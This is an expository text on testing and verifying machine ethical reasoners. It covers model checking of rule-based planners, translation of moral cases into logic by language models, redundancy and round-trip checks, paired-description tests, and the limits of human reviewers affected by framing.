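For the formal check, Dennis and colleagues used a scenario in which another aircraft flies straight at ETHAN's. The rules of the air require a right turn, but this has failed to avoid the other aircraft. The planner then offers three plans. A left turn breaks the right-turn rule. A return to base risks hitting an aircraft. An emergency landing carries the same risk, breaks a height rule and may hit objects on the ground. A model checker explored all 54 states that could result from each plan succeeding or failing, and confirmed each of four properties in under half a minute. Each property has the form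 "if the chosen plan violates this concern, every untried plan violates this concern or one at least as serious".

These four properties do not guarantee that ETHAN picks the most ethical option. If the left turn has failed and ETHAN picks the emergency landing over the return to base, all four still hold, because the return to base also risks hitting an aircraft. Yet the landing is worse by ETHAN's own ranking. Dennis and colleagues note that further properties of the same sort can establish that ETHAN always takes the most ethical option. But a proof only establishes that a formula holds, and the formula can be a poor translation of what its writer intended, just as a logical form can be a poor translation of a story.

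The proof takes the labels on the plans as given. Dennis and colleagues hand-wrote a stand-in planner for each scenario, which returned every plan with its violations already attached. ETHAN also infers that all is well whenever it has no belief that the brakes have failed, so a missing failure report has the same effect as a report that nothing is wrong.

The ranking comes from outside too, and the paper accidentally shows why that matters. In a scenario where the brakes fail on the runway, the text ranks hitting a manned aircraft as the worst outcome and damaging ETHAN's own aircraft as the mildest, but the printed program reverses these ranks. This is almost certainly a printing error, since the paper reports that the aircraft turns off the runway. With the printed ranks, it would continue straight towards the manned aircraft, and a proof that it obeys its ranking would still succeed.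 Properties that state the intended order separately, as the four above do, would fail and expose the error, but they would not expose a bad order that the designers wrote in both places.

*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* describes a more thorough version of this check, for a robot that ranks its tasks by Asimov's laws of robotics. The model checker tested every possible combination of labels for two or three candidate tasks, so the result holds whatever the labels are. For the same reason, the result cannot show whether any particular label is right.

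### The house that would not evacuate

Designers can also check a program against particular scenarios in which they know what it ought to do. *Specifying Agent Ethics* recounts how this went for a smart home that reasons by double effect, using a reimplementation of HERA. The house is on fire at night, and people can leave only if they can see. In simplified form:

```
lights_on       := turn_lights_on                     u(lights_on) = -1
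people_can_see  := lights_on or daylight
people_leave    := evacuation_attempt and people_can_see
people_are_safe := people_leave or not danger         u(people_are_safe) = +10
```

The model gives `lights_on` a value of -1 for the electricity it uses, so turning on the lights counts as a bad event. If the lights stay off, nobody gets out, so `lights_on` is also a but-for cause of everyone's safety. The principle of double effect forbids causing a good event through a bad one, so the house does not evacuate. The designers intended it to evacuate, but they missed the problem when they wrote the model, in which each line looks sensible. They set out to verify that the house always evacuates in a fire, by day or night, which is a property that people who disagree about moral theory can accept.

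The designers could not at first agree on a repair, but they now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a consequence of the lights being on. The lights would then have a utility of 0, and a new variable for electricity, which causes nothing else, would have a utility of -1. The bad event would no longer be a means to anything, the utilities would sum to 9, and the house would evacuate.

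The same change leads HERA to permit pushing the man off the footbridge, once a modeller gives his death a separate variable from the collision. If the designers make this change routinely, the property about fires will pass without revealing that the footbridge verdict has changed. Detecting that requires a separate property about the footbridge. Scenario checks are much better at stopping old mistakes from returning than at finding ones nobody has imagined.

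### Comparing several translations

A solver checks whether two logical forms are equivalent by searching for a situation in which exactly one of them is true. If none exists, they are equivalent. Otherwise the solver can display the situation it found. Given `hurt(cyclist)` and `badly_hurt(cyclist)`, it would return a case in which the cyclist has a mild injury. This shows the user how the two forms differ, but not which fits the story.

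Amazon Web Services uses such comparisons in a commercial product called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, a paper first released in November 2025, explain the method. Language models first translate the policy into a list of variables, each with a description in English, and a set of logical rules. Experts can then vet the result. When the chatbot answers a question, the service proceeds roughly as follows:

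```
1. Each of k language models translates the question and answer into
   premises P and a conclusion C, using only the policy's variables.
2. The confidence in a pair (P, C) is the share of the k translations
   that imply "if P then C" without implying that P is false.
3. If the confidence is below the threshold, report "ambiguous" and stop.
4. Otherwise a solver compares the pair with the policy rules M:
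      M rules out P          ->  impossible
      M and P rule out C     ->  invalid
      M and P imply C        ->  valid
      none of these          ->  satisfiable (could be true or false)
```

The proviso in step 2 matters because a conditional with a false first half counts as true, which caused the problem in Singh's definitions. If two of three models translate an answer as "you cannot enter the park" and the third as "you can", the pairs get confidences of 2/3 and 1/3. By default all three must agree, so the service does not approve the answer.

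An and colleagues illustrate the final step with a senior who has $35.40 for a low-season visit to a park. The chatbot answers that this is not enough. Under the park's rules on discounts, fees and tax, the visit costs $35.75, but only about $35.34 if the visitor first buys $9 of credits. The solver therefore reports that the chatbot's answer does not follow from the rules. Solvers are very good at this kind of work, but they can start only after the translation is finished.

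To measure the benefit of redundancy, An and colleagues built a dataset called ConditionalQA-logic from questions about policy documents. It has 377 valid answers and 186 invalid ones. They made most of the invalid ones by removing or altering the conditions in correct answers. They ran every item three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions. *Soundness* is the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. *Recall* is the share of valid answers that the service approves.

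| Method | Right approvals (of 1,131) | Wrong approvals (of 558) | Soundness | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No redundancy | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 28.0% |
| Three translations, two must agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 16.9% |
| Three translations, all must agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 14.9% |

A service that never approved anything would score 100% on soundness, so An and colleagues also report recall. Among approvals alone, 7.8% were wrong without redundancy and 5.6% were wrong with three-way agreement. Requiring agreement cut the number of approvals roughly in half and left 10 wrong ones, whereas dropping approvals at random to the same total would have left about 14. The gain is therefore real but smaller than it appears from the soundness figures. Three language models that voted directly on each answer, with no logic, scored 98.2% soundness and 32.4% recall, much like the single translation.

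A refusal from an airline's chatbot does little harm because a staff member can take over. A medical reasoner could often wait for a person too. A car about to hit somebody has no time to wait for a person, or even for the service, which takes 5 to 15 seconds per answer.

Redundancy catches differences between translators, but a framing can mislead all of them in the same direction. When the man in the story about the tea insisted on his innocence, three of the four models blamed him. If three parsers reacted the same way, they would all write `overrode_choice`, and the confidence would be 1.0. To guard against framing, a designer therefore has to vary the text as well as the translator and accept a verdict only if it stays the same across several retellings, which would lower recall further.

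When the service finds an ambiguity, it returns two conflicting translations and a situation in which they give different results. A program could turn these into a question for the user, such as "Could the cyclist walk?" An and colleagues also feed the solver's findings back to the chatbot so that it can revise its answer. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of valid answers from 9% to 46%. This is a reasonable way to revise answers, but an ethical reasoner should not use the same loop to revise the description of a moral case until it passes, because that would automate the tailoring of maxims.

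### Translating back and forth

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, check a translation by sending it through English and back:

1. A language model translates the text into logic.
2. Working only from the logic, the model writes an English version.
3. Working only from that English version, it translates into logic again.
4. An SMT solver checks whether the forms from steps 1 and 3 are equivalent.

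If they differ, a language model acting as judge looks for the earliest step that lost the meaning. The system repairs that step, redoes the later ones and checks again, up to three times. The method's main advantage is that nobody needs to supply a correct translation for comparison.

Amrollahi and colleagues tried it on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code. The table gives the share of rules that passed the solver's check.

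| Rules | Translator | Before repair | After repair, translator as judge | After repair, Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 66.2% | 77.9% | 94.7% |

GPT-5.2 judged its own work poorly. It attributed the fault to the first translation in 83% of its diagnoses on traffic rules and 97% on wildlife rules, mostly because it was prompted to check the steps in order and stop at the first fault. The results were the best in the table when Claude was the judge and GPT-5.2 still did the repairs.

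Amrollahi and colleagues warn that agreement between the two translations does not guarantee that they are faithful to the original. If the first translation drops a condition, the English version and the second translation will lack it too, and the solver will find that the two translations match. Suppose a doctor is already treating the cyclist when Ana arrives, and the parser leaves the doctor out. The English version then describes a hurt cyclist and a promise, and the translation passes the check even though it omits the most important fact in the story.

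As an independent test, Amrollahi and colleagues compared each original rule with the English version from step 2, using a small language model that estimates whether one sentence implies another. Across all their repair methods, the model classed the English version as unrelated to the original or in conflict with it for 16% of the rules that passed the solver's check and 28% of those that failed. Passing is therefore some evidence that the two versions match. Both figures are imprecise because the small model makes mistakes, especially on legal text.

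A faithful first translation can still fail the check if a later step goes wrong. Amrollahi and colleagues call agreement "necessary but not sufficient", but it is necessary only for the round trip as a whole to be faithful. When Claude judged its own translations, it blamed the last step in 55% of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 60% for wildlife rules.

The check is much better at catching errors in logical structure than loaded predicates. No repair method could fix 26 of the rules, and these had recurring features such as nested "and" and "or", numerical limits that depend on something else, and exceptions that came back from English with their meaning reversed. Moral rules are full of exceptions, so a check that catches these reversals is useful. Loaded predicates are harder to catch because, as Amrollahi and colleagues observe, the English versions tend to repeat the names of the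 predicates. If the parser has written `overrode_choice` for the man's question about the tea, the English version will probably state that he overrode his girlfriend's choice, and the second translation will restore `overrode_choice` exactly. The check would then miss the moral judgement that the framing put into the logical form.

### Consistent, stable and wrong

Some checks need only one translation, but they are weaker than checking equivalence. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) translates engineering requirements into linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A filter rejects any output that is malformed, contradicts itself, or would be true whatever happened. Of the system's outputs, 86.2% passed the filter, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference translation.

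Quansah and Bonnah report that the filter misses 71.6% of the wrong translations, but their pass rates imply that it misses about 81%. If 86.2% of outputs pass and 27.8% are right, then 58.4% are wrong and pass, out of 72.2% that are wrong. In a sample of undetected errors, the most common fault was a misplaced scope, such as "if p holds until q, then r" instead of "p holds until the point where q implies r". Both are sensible requirements, so the filter accepts either one. The reference may not be the only faithful translation, so 27.8% could be a little low. The translator is also small by current standards. A stronger one would make fewer mistakes, but the filter would be no better at recognising a coherent formula that expresses the wrong requirement.

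Rewarding the translator for passing the filter did help in training. Without that reward, only 18.2% of the outputs matched the reference. Training a system to pass a check can therefore be useful even when passing is weak evidence that an output is correct, but this depends on the check, as an experiment at Google DeepMind shows.

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small language model to argue well about moral dilemmas, with the model itself as judge of which of two arguments was better. They took the dilemmas from classic novels. A language model encoded each one as a premise and two duties, and the solver Z3 confirmed that either duty could be met alone but not both together, which 156 of 185 candidates satisfied. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues point out that Z3 checked the encoding and not the story. They then tested the model on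 other material:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict reverses when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more consistent when the order of the options changed, but slightly worse at the things that consistency was supposed to indicate. These two declines are small and come from one small model, but two variants of the training gave the same overall pattern. A simpler intervention produced a starker contrast. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues put four worked examples in the untrained model's prompt, reversals fell to 2.1% and acceptance of the user's framing rose to 29.0%. Stability under one kind of change is therefore no evidence of stability under another, so a test of robustness to framing has to change the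 framing.

### Testing with pairs of descriptions

Since nobody can prove that a parser is faithful, a tester has to measure how the parser and the reasoner behave together. The natural unit is a pair of descriptions. Before running the program, people decide for each pair whether the two verdicts should be the same or different. The test then gives two error rates:

```
false-change rate  a = pairs that should agree but get different verdicts
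                       / all pairs that should agree
missed-change rate b = pairs that should differ but get the same verdict
                       / all pairs that should differ
```

A program that always answers "permissible" has a = 0 and b = 1. A program that ignores the description and picks its verdicts at random gives different verdicts with the same probability p on both sorts of pair, so a = p and b = 1 - p. The two rates add up to 1 in both cases. A program is responding to what matters only to the extent that a + b is below 1.

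Raza and Milic-Frayling use a similar idea to check single constraints. In one logic puzzle, Stacy does not repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs. A language model writes an example that fits this constraint (Stacy repairs radios and Yolanda televisions) and one that breaks it (both repair televisions). A solver then checks that the formal version allows the first and excludes the second. A translation with "some type" in place of "any type" fails because it allows both to repair televisions. With GPT-4, only 21.7% of a set of law school admission puzzles passed this check, but every answer that passed was correct after they fixed errors in the answer key.

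The failures came with GPT-3.5. In one, the model merged "Gary is nice" and "Gary is kind" into a single predicate, and no example separated them, though Raza and Milic-Frayling note that "Gary is nice but not kind" could have. In another, the model translated "Fiona is quiet" as its opposite in both the formal version and the example, so the two agreed. Because a model can repeat its own mistake in this way, the model that parses the cases should not also write the test.

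Ana's story shows how the rates behave. A coarse program records only whether there was a promise and whether somebody is injured, and lets any injury outweigh any promise. A finer program has the toy rules for trivial promises and bad injuries. Suppose both programs' parsers misread "gave her word" as merely saying something. The table shows the verdicts on staying with the cyclist before and after each change.

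| Change in the description | Should the verdict change? | Coarse program | Finer program |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Promised" becomes "gave her word" (grazed knee) | No | Obligatory, obligatory | Forbidden, permissible |
| The bicycle is red (bad injury) | No | Obligatory, obligatory | Obligatory, obligatory |
| A bad injury becomes a grazed knee | Yes | Obligatory, obligatory | Obligatory, forbidden |
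| The walk becomes an urgent drive to hospital (bad injury) | Yes | Obligatory, obligatory | Obligatory, no verdict |
| A doctor is already treating the cyclist (bad injury) | Yes | Obligatory, obligatory | Obligatory, obligatory |

The coarse program makes no false changes and misses all three real ones. The finer program makes one false change out of two and misses one real change out of three, with one pair undecided. A tester who only reworded the story would prefer the coarse program.

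If the cyclist in the top row had been badly hurt, the finer program would have found staying obligatory with or without a promise, and the parser's mistake would not have changed the verdict. Rewording a case can reveal a mistake only when the verdict depends on the reworded fact, so a test made of random paraphrases of easy cases will make the program look more reliable than it is.

Testers should report the rate of undecided pairs separately. If refusals counted as successes, a program could improve its score by refusing more often, as it can with soundness. Testers should also run each description several times, because the rate of chance disagreement is the minimum for the false-change rate. Where people agree on the right verdict, the test should check for that verdict. Otherwise, a program that required Ana to stay for a grazed knee and forbade her to stay for a bad injury would pass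 the third row.

Small tests support only weak claims. If a program makes no errors on n independent pairs, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence, so a claim of "under 1%" needs around 300 error-free pairs of each sort. Some pairs will also have no agreed label. If Ana helps "a man" in one description and "her brother" in the other, a tester could expect the same verdict on both from a utilitarian reasoner but different verdicts from one that recognizes duties to relatives.

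Proof can replace some of the testing with pairs of descriptions. A solver can search for two logical forms that differ only in the names of the people, or only in the order of the facts, but receive different verdicts. If it proves that none exist, no test pair needs to check the reasoner for that kind of change. Searching Olson's logic for equivalent purposes with different verdicts could have found the murder that becomes forbidden once "Jan is Jan" is added to the purpose. Test pairs are still needed to check the step from text to logic.

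### What a fixed vocabulary hides

Nearly all these checks depend on a fixed vocabulary of predicates from which the parser must choose. Without one, a model may write `hurt` on one occasion and `injured` on another, and a solver will treat them as unrelated. Written definitions also help. When Quansah and Bonnah removed the definitions of the basic statements from their system's input, the share of translations equivalent to the reference fell from 27.8% to 19.3%. In Ana's case, defining `promised` as "any undertaking to another person, including giving one's word" would probably remove the false change in the top row of the table.

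Amrollahi and colleagues, whose legal vocabularies run to nearly 200 predicates, advise that each predicate should express a single concept and that a numerical limit should appear as a quantity, not inside a predicate's name. This advice also suits moral vocabularies. A designer could replace `badly_hurt` with plainer facts, such as whether the cyclist can walk and how long an ambulance will take, and let a rule state when an injury counts as bad. Some of the judgement then moves from the parser to the rules, where people can read it and a proof can use it.

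But a parser with a fixed vocabulary can only output what that vocabulary can express. Three translators limited to MedEthEx's scales would all leave out the newborn who shares a home with the contagious patient, and they could still agree completely. Translating the scores into English and back would lose nothing further, so it would not reveal the omission. Agreement tends to rise as the vocabulary gets poorer, and it would be perfect with a single predicate that applied to every case. Comparing a description that includes the newborn with one that doesn't would expose the gap, but only if someone had thought of that detail.

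When a text doesn't fit the vocabulary, the best outcome is a visible failure. Amazon's service can report that it found no translation and return the passages it could not handle. A model may instead choose the nearest available predicate. Among the rules they could not repair, Amrollahi and colleagues found some with such gaps in the vocabulary. They noticed the gaps because the two translations had used different substitutes, and a rule would have passed if both had used the same one.

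Adding predicates can also introduce overlap. An and colleagues, who obtained 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules from a 274-page document, report that variables with overlapping meanings lead to inconsistent translations. Their system reduces the overlap by merging variables whose text is similar, which is sensible for a refund policy. In a moral vocabulary, however, "killed" and "let die" appear in much the same sentences. A program that merged them would treat killing and letting die as morally equivalent, although ethicists have long disagreed about whether they are.

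A designer can at least make omissions visible by requiring the parser to link every clause of the description either to a predicate or to a list of things left out. An ordinary program could then check that no clause is missing from both. With the toy vocabulary, Ana's list would contain the red bicycle and the doctor, and the program could not determine which of them matters.

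## What human review can catch

A reviewer who reads the list of clauses omitted from Ana's story will probably see at once that the doctor matters and the red bicycle doesn't. This is the best reason to involve people. They can write the logical form themselves, approve the rules and vocabulary once in advance, check each translated case, or judge the final verdict.

| Where a person steps in | What the person sees | Cost | What stays hidden |
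|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the logical form | The description and the available predicates | Skilled work on every case | Facts missing from the description, and the writer's own slant |
| Approving the rules, vocabulary and background facts | The general rules, but no real cases | Hours or days, once | Every later mistake in translating a case |
| Checking each translated case | The description beside its logical form | Reading time on every case | Facts missing from the description |
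| Judging the verdict | The verdict, and perhaps the proof | Little, on every case | Wrong facts that happen to give a plausible verdict |

### Transcribing cases by hand

The best-documented attempt to have people write moral cases in a formal language is SIROCCO, a program that finds past decisions relevant to a new case in engineering ethics. Its users reach the verdict themselves. The cases in McLaren and Ashley's *Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO* (1999, in the conference volume *Case-Based Reasoning Research and Development*) came from the ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers, which had published more than 400.

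Transcribers wrote each case as a numbered list of facts. They chose from 70 types of people and things, 190 types of fact (such as "hires the services of") and 11 ways of placing facts in time. A website gave them instructions, definitions and 47 finished examples, and a program checked their syntax.

In one case, a technician takes samples from drums on a client's land and believes that they contain hazardous waste. The technician's supervisor, Engineer B, says only to document the samples, and the client later has another firm remove the drums. The board decided that Engineer B should have been more forthright about the danger. The published transcription has 14 facts, and some of them differ from the text:

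| Published text | Transcription |
|---|---|
| Engineer B informs the client of drums with "questionable material" | Engineer B provides limited information to the client |
| If the waste is hazardous, the law requires notifying the authorities | The technician knows that the authorities should hear of the "hazard or potential hazard" |
| Engineer B holds back because the client does other business with the firm | Omitted |
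| Engineer B suggests removing the drums | Omitted |

Each choice is defensible, but "provides limited information" is already close to the board's criticism. The transcribers also had to record the board's conclusions, so they knew how each case had ended. One of the two omitted facts counts against Engineer B, and the other counts in Engineer B's favour.

McLaren and Ashley list the judgements that their instructions leave to transcribers: which facts are relevant, which unstated facts to add, whether a sentence contains one fact or several, and which of several near-synonyms to use. By 1999, at least six people had used the website to add 35 cases. The paper gives no measure of agreement between transcribers, which would require two people to transcribe the same case.

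The paper concludes that SIROCCO "is not overly sensitive to small variations in case description". The evidence is indirect, because the experiment used one transcription of each of 64 cases and varied how strictly the program matched them. The program counts how often each type of fact occurs in each of two cases, multiplies the two counts for each type and adds the products. For the drums case and a related case, the sum is 10.

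A second transcriber might have left out the other firm's removal of the drums, which McLaren and Ashley say one could consider irrelevant. The sum would then be 9. A transcriber who kept closer to the text and wrote that Engineer B "informs" the client would have produced a sum of 11, but the central complaint about Engineer B would have been harder to see. The published count also treats "does not inform" as an instance of "informs". SIROCCO's matching is stable partly because it ignores differences that a verdict would depend on. This is acceptable for a search tool, and McLaren and Ashley plan a second, finer stage of matching. A reasoner returning a verdict from the same facts would have to account for those differences.

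McLaren (2003) reports in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* that SIROCCO was better at retrieval than a program that searched the full text of the cases, partly because experts had linked principles to particular facts.

Law offers a closer test of agreement, since lawyers can encode the same statute separately. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2021), in *Converting Copyright Legislation into Machine-Executable Code*, asked legally trained people to do this with Australian legislation. Their encodings were significantly more similar when they had first agreed on the key terms, but they still interpreted the text in different ways. Moral descriptions probably leave more room for disagreement than statutes, whose drafters try to be precise.

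### Vetting a policy once

Approving the rules in advance is attractive because the cost doesn't grow with the number of cases. Amazon's service for checking chatbots, whose solver compares several translations of each answer, also lets experts vet the formal version of the company's policy. An and colleagues describe what the experts get:

- a list of warnings about contradictory rules and unused variables;
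- the rules in a formal notation, or in English sentences built from fixed templates such as "if ... then ...";
- test questions, which either the experts or a solver can write.

When the solver generates a question, it has already proved what answer the rules imply, so if an expert disagrees with that answer, the fault must be in the rules and not in the translation of the question.

An and colleagues tried this on an airline's refund policy. One rule in the automatic version denied a refund to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated. Another gave a refund to anyone the airline had refused to let board. Both rules applied to a passenger refused at the gate, so the service reported that such a passenger was impossible, and the experts could trace the problem to a missing exception. They also found questions the policy left open, such as whether a passenger who travelled after a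 five-hour delay was entitled to a refund.

| | Before vetting | After vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved (of 44) | 11 | 20 |
| Incorrect answers approved (of 18) | 2 | 0 |

Vetting took several person-hours for this one policy. The system approved none of the 18 incorrect answers, which is encouraging, but with so small a test the true rate of wrong approvals could still be about 15%. The experts had also run some of the test questions while repairing the rules, and only about a third of the questions were new to the system.

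The harder problem for ethical reasoners is that no one has the authority to settle what "harm" means in the way an airline can settle what its refund policy means. Ethicists who review a moral vocabulary can find contradictions and gaps, but where the wording is open to interpretation, they are choosing a moral view, much as the ethicist who scores the cases for GenEth does.

### Can people read formal rules?

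Vetting also depends on people being able to tell what a set of formal rules permits. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether 62 people could do this. The title refers to signal temporal logic, which is used to specify how quantities must behave over time, for instance that a robot must stay within an area until a certain moment.

Participants saw a map of a capture-the-flag game and a specification that limited how the blue team could move. They had to decide whether the specification was valid (every plan that satisfied it would win), allowed plans in which blue lost, or could not be satisfied by any plan. Each person judged 30 specifications and earned money for correct answers.

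The average score was 45%. Random guessing would have scored 33%, but answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid. Participants leaned towards "valid". They were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that let blue lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped once they found one winning plan, although the question was about all plans.

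The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation between familiarity and score was weak (0.28). They were also very confident, and as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so a designer would learn almost nothing by asking them whether they were sure.

Older studies reviewed by Siu and colleagues reached similar conclusions. Rick Vinter and colleagues found that computer scientists trained in a specification language often fell back on everyday reasoning, especially when the formulas referred to familiar things. Short courses helped them read the notation but not interpret it correctly, and years of experience predicted accuracy best. Moral predicates nearly always refer to familiar things. A reviewer who reads `promised(Ana, meet(Ben))` assumes the ordinary meaning of promising, including that giving one's word counts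 as a promise, whether or not the parser and the rules treat it that way.

The experiment has limits as evidence about ethical reasoners. The game was new to the participants, their training was brief, and most had no background in logic. The specifications concerned robot movements and were much harder to follow than a moral rule such as "whoever can help a badly hurt person has a duty to help". But approving a moral rule also requires considering every case it covers, and participants were worst at noticing the cases in which a specification went wrong. Such experiments are rare. Of 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described specifications in temporal logic as interpretable, none had tested the claim on people other than their authors.

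### Checking one translated case

Comparing a story with its logical form should be easier than judging a whole set of rules, since the reviewer has only one situation to think about. Work by Ben Greenman and colleagues, which Siu and colleagues also discuss, gives some support for this. Students and researchers who knew temporal logic made many mistakes when they translated English into formulas, but tended to do well when they translated formulas into English. People may therefore be better at checking a parser's output than at translating stories into logic themselves.

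Sovrano, Dominici and colleagues (2025) directly measure the effect of wording in *Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?*, using dilemmas about software projects. A language model wrote pairs of dilemmas with the same facts, but one dilemma in each pair also had a phrase that nudged the reader towards the worse option. The model translated both into Prolog, and the pipeline kept a pair only if both programs reached the same decision in the same number of steps.

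The pipeline then gave a model only the Prolog facts and had it write the dilemma in prose again. A program scored how similar this version was to the original wording, and the pipeline discarded any candidate that scored 0.65 or lower on a scale where 1 means the same. This check and the others together rejected most of the candidates.

Three computer scientists then examined 120 of the dilemmas that had passed the automatic filters. By majority vote, 88% of the programs matched their dilemma, so human review caught mismatches in roughly one in eight that the filters had missed. However, the reviewers were less consistent on this question than on any other, with 81% agreement. Chance explains much of that agreement, since two people who each approved 85% of the programs at random would agree on about 75% of them.

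The automatic comparison was too coarse to detect framing. Sovrano and colleagues required the two versions of a dilemma to have a similarity of at least 0.90 (0.85 for those that tested framing effects), so that they would differ only in the nudge. A filter that accepts any similarity above 0.65 will therefore let through much larger changes than the nudge. A person reading the reconstructed prose might well notice such a change. If the parser had written `overrode_choice` for the question about the tea, a reader could object, knowing that the man had only asked whether his girlfriend was sure.

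The reconstruction also leaves out the Prolog axioms, which hold the background assumptions about good engineering practice, so a reader would see the facts of the case but not the assumptions that turn them into a decision. The pipeline produced a separate one-sentence description of the axioms, and the experts found the axioms appropriate for 96% of the programs. A moral reasoner would need a similar description, because a reviewer who reads only about Ana, Ben and the cyclist won't notice that the program lacks the fact that Ana can't be in two places at once.

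### Reviewers are subject to framing too

Wording that misleads a parser can also mislead a human reviewer. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read the same options described in terms of deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, while under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, 22% chose the first programme. This 50-point difference implies that at least half of the people would have answered differently if they had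 read the other wording.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) that professional philosophers' answers to moral problems shifted with wording and order about as much as other academics' answers did. They gave both groups the disease problem in one of two wordings, and trolley cases in different orders. Making people wait and consider other ways of describing the case didn't reduce the effects, and philosophers who reported expertise on these issues did no better.

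This is strong evidence against relying on a reviewer's training alone, but it concerns problems that researchers chose because they produce large effects. Joanna Demaree-Cotton argues in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (2016) that critics of moral intuition have overstated how much framing effects undermine it. Reliability depends on how likely a judgement is to change with the framing, and a statistically significant difference between two groups may come from a small minority of participants. From the published experiments, she estimated that about four in five judgements would stay the same when the framing changed.

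Both findings can be true, but the value of human review depends on which better describes the cases that reach a reviewer. Demaree-Cotton's estimate is probably the better guide to ordinary cases. If a slanted description misleads the parser, but four in five reviewers would judge the case as they would from a fair description, a reviewer is worth having. The estimate is optimistic here for two reasons. A comparison between groups reveals only the net shift, because changes of judgement in opposite directions cancel out. Also, a sensible designer will send reviewers the unclear cases, in which judgements are likely to be least stable, as they were among the language models that judged retold Reddit conflicts.

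It is also unclear whether people are much steadier than the models they would supervise. The models changed about 24% of their verdicts when the same conflict was told from another point of view, and Demaree-Cotton's estimate implies a rate of about 20% for people. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the figures give no reason to assume that human verdicts are stable enough to measure the models against.

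### Aids for the reviewer

Several aids try to change the reviewer's task into one that people do better. Only some of them have evidence behind them.

| Aid | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| English text in place of formulas | Siu and colleagues: people preferred it, but were no more accurate |
| Template sentences, test questions and solver findings together | An and colleagues: better results in one case study, with no test of each aid alone |
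| Examples of what a rule permits, shown beside it | Proposed by Siu and colleagues |
| Choosing the valid specification from several | Proposed by Siu and colleagues |
| Translating the logical form back into prose | Sovrano and colleagues: used as an automatic filter, not tested on human readers |
| Two reviewers with different descriptions of one case | Only an idea |

Siu and colleagues showed participants specifications as formulas, indented English or decision trees, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the formats. The English was a literal rendering of the symbols, and better prose might have helped. Still, if unfamiliar symbols had been the main obstacle, replacing them with words should have made some difference. The participants' difficulty seems to have been working out what the rules implied.

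Worked consequences address that difficulty because reviewers don't have to imagine the awkward cases themselves. For example, most reviewers would approve the toy rule for Ana in template English, "If a person is badly hurt and Ana can help, then Ana has a duty to help." But a solver might use the same rules to produce a case in which the cyclist is badly hurt and Ana's promise to Ben is *not* trivial, and report that the program reaches no verdict. The gap in the rules is then obvious.

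A solver would never produce the case of the doctor, however, because the toy vocabulary has no predicate for doctors. Test questions from people who haven't seen the vocabulary are a better way to find such gaps, and the airline's test suite included questions written by three people.

Asking reviewers to choose between specifications is meant to counter the habit of approving whatever they are shown. A reviewer who sees one logical form and the question "is this right?" can easily say yes, but choosing between `hurt(cyclist)` and `badly_hurt(cyclist)` requires going back to the story. The conflicting translations that An and colleagues obtain for ambiguous answers would make suitable pairs, but when all the translators make the same mistake, there is no conflict to show the reviewer.

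The last aid in the table would test whether wording affects the reviewers, much as a designer can test the parser. One reviewer reads Ana's account and the other reads Ben's, or a third person rewrites the story without its loaded words, and the designer compares their judgements. A single disagreement is poor evidence that the wording caused it, because people also disagree when they read the same wording. If two reviewers each read a different wording of the disease problem, and their choices followed the published percentages, they would disagree about 62% of the time. If both read the version about saving lives, they would still disagree about 40% of the time. The designer would therefore need several reviewers for each description, which is practical when testing a program before release but rarely when deciding a single case.

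### An independent check or an echo

Suppose that a parser mistranslates 10 cases in 100 and that a reviewer catches 60% of its mistakes, so four remain. Now suppose that five of the ten mistakes come from slanted descriptions that also sway the reviewer, who catches only one of those five and three of the other five. Then six mistakes remain. These numbers are invented, but in general, review removes fewer errors the more the reviewer's mistakes coincide with the parser's. If the reviewer was tested on neutrally worded cases, the designer may still believe that the reviewer catches 60%.

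The order of the work affects how often the reviewer and the parser make the same mistakes. A reviewer who sees the parser's logical form first and then looks for faults is in much the same position as the people who judged specifications for the blue team, and is likely to approve. Instead, the reviewer could answer a few plain questions from the story before seeing any logical form, such as how badly the cyclist was hurt, whether anyone else was helping, and what Ben would lose if Ana didn't come. A program can then compare the answers with the parser's facts and show the reviewer only the differences. This takes a little more time per case and hasn't been tested on ethical reasoners, but it lets the reviewer form a view before seeing the parser's choice of words.

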